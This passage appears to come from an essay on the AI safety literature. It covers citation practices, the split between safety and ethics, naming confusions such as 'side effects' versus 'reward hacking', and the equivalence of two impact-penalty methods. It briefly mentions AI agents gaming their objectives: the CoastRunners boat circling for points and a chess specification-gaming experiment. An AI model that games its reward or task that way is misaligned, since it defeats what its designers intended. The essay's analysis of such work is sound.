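Roytburg and Miller found a much sharper division between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as bias in systems already in use. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and narrowed them to 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of the collaborations between authors, 83.1% stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. But about half of the authors in that network had written on both subjects to some degree,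 so the 83.1% figure depends on how the study sorts authors into fields.

To select papers for their study, Roytburg and Miller collected 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields. They kept papers that matched at least one term, had a language model check the results, and then classified each paper by its share of safety terms. They excluded preprints, partly because these had not been reviewed, and their sample never included forum posts. A change of vocabulary can therefore determine whether such a study includes an idea. A paper that used only an older term would be missing from the sample if the surveys had dropped that term.

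### Did the forum sources become too familiar to cite?

Authors may also stop citing a source because its idea has become common knowledge. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." Physicists, for example, use calculus without citing Newton because every reader already knows it.

This description doesn't fit the side-effects papers well, because they don't treat low impact as common knowledge. They cite "Concrete Problems" for the idea, so the credit went to the paper that gave the problem its current name. They also explain from the beginning what a side effect is and why a penalty needs a baseline. Neither the citation nor the explanation would be necessary if every reader knew the idea. Most machine-learning researchers had probably never read the 2012 post, so they can't have forgotten it.

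Wei Dai's 2003 message about genes and brains doesn't fit this explanation either. A source becomes too obvious to mention only after its idea is widely known, and hardly anyone noticed this message.

Niven is the best candidate for what Merton called obliteration by incorporation. His word "wirehead" spread so far that authors now use it without thinking of his fiction, and Africa and Ting could give it a different origin without the mistake looking odd. Merton's idea applies only to the word, since Niven had no theory of reward functions for later papers to incorporate.

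### One name for two things, and two names for one

In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do.

Jingle, the use of one name for different things, is easy to find even in these few papers. Krakovna and colleagues use "side effects" for unnecessary changes to the environment. Lindner and colleagues open with a wider description: any departure from the designer's intent that comes from something the designer didn't anticipate, "such as the possibility to exploit a game". By that description, the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners produced a side effect. "Concrete Problems" would have called the boat's behavior reward hacking, which the paper treats as a separate problem from side effects.

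Africa and Ting cite the chess experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues as work on reward hacking, although the paper's title in their reference list calls it "specification gaming". Their description is correct only in the broad sense of "reward hacking", which covers any cheating on a task.

The name "AI safety" has the same problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a simple and appealing definition of AI safety, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organizations talk about their work. That definition would include making a hiring program less biased, which Roytburg and Miller would classify as ethics.

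"Safetywashing", a word for making safety work look better than it is, has also come to be used in two ways. Roytburg and Miller report that it is used to criticize researchers who treat benchmark results as substitutes for ethical standards. Transformer uses it for companies that warn of catastrophe and then reassure the public by pointing to their own safety research.

Jangle is harder to establish, because someone has to show that two names really do refer to the same thing. Krakovna and colleagues did this for two of their own methods. The older one, relative reachability, subtracts a penalty when the agent makes states harder to reach. The newer one adds a reward when the agent could still carry out possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in a vase. Suppose the agent would need *n* steps to reach some future goal, and would have needed *m* steps if it had done nothing so far.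 With a discount of γ per step,

future-task reward = min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

reachability penalty = γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ).

The reward and the penalty add up to γᵐ, which the agent can't change. If γ is 0.9 and *m* is 2, the total is 0.81. An agent that now needs three steps gets a reward of about 0.73 under one method or a penalty of about 0.08 under the other. An agent that has broken the vase and can never reach the goal gets a reward of 0 or a penalty of 0.81. Raising the reward therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount, so the two methods give the agent the same incentives. The proof requires a world without chance events and the same baseline for both methods.

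Lindner and colleagues made such comparisons easier by writing most impact penalties as versions of one formula, so a reader can ignore the names and check which parts differ. Readers can't compare "optimization daemon" and "mesa-optimizer" this way, because Arbital never defined "optimizer".
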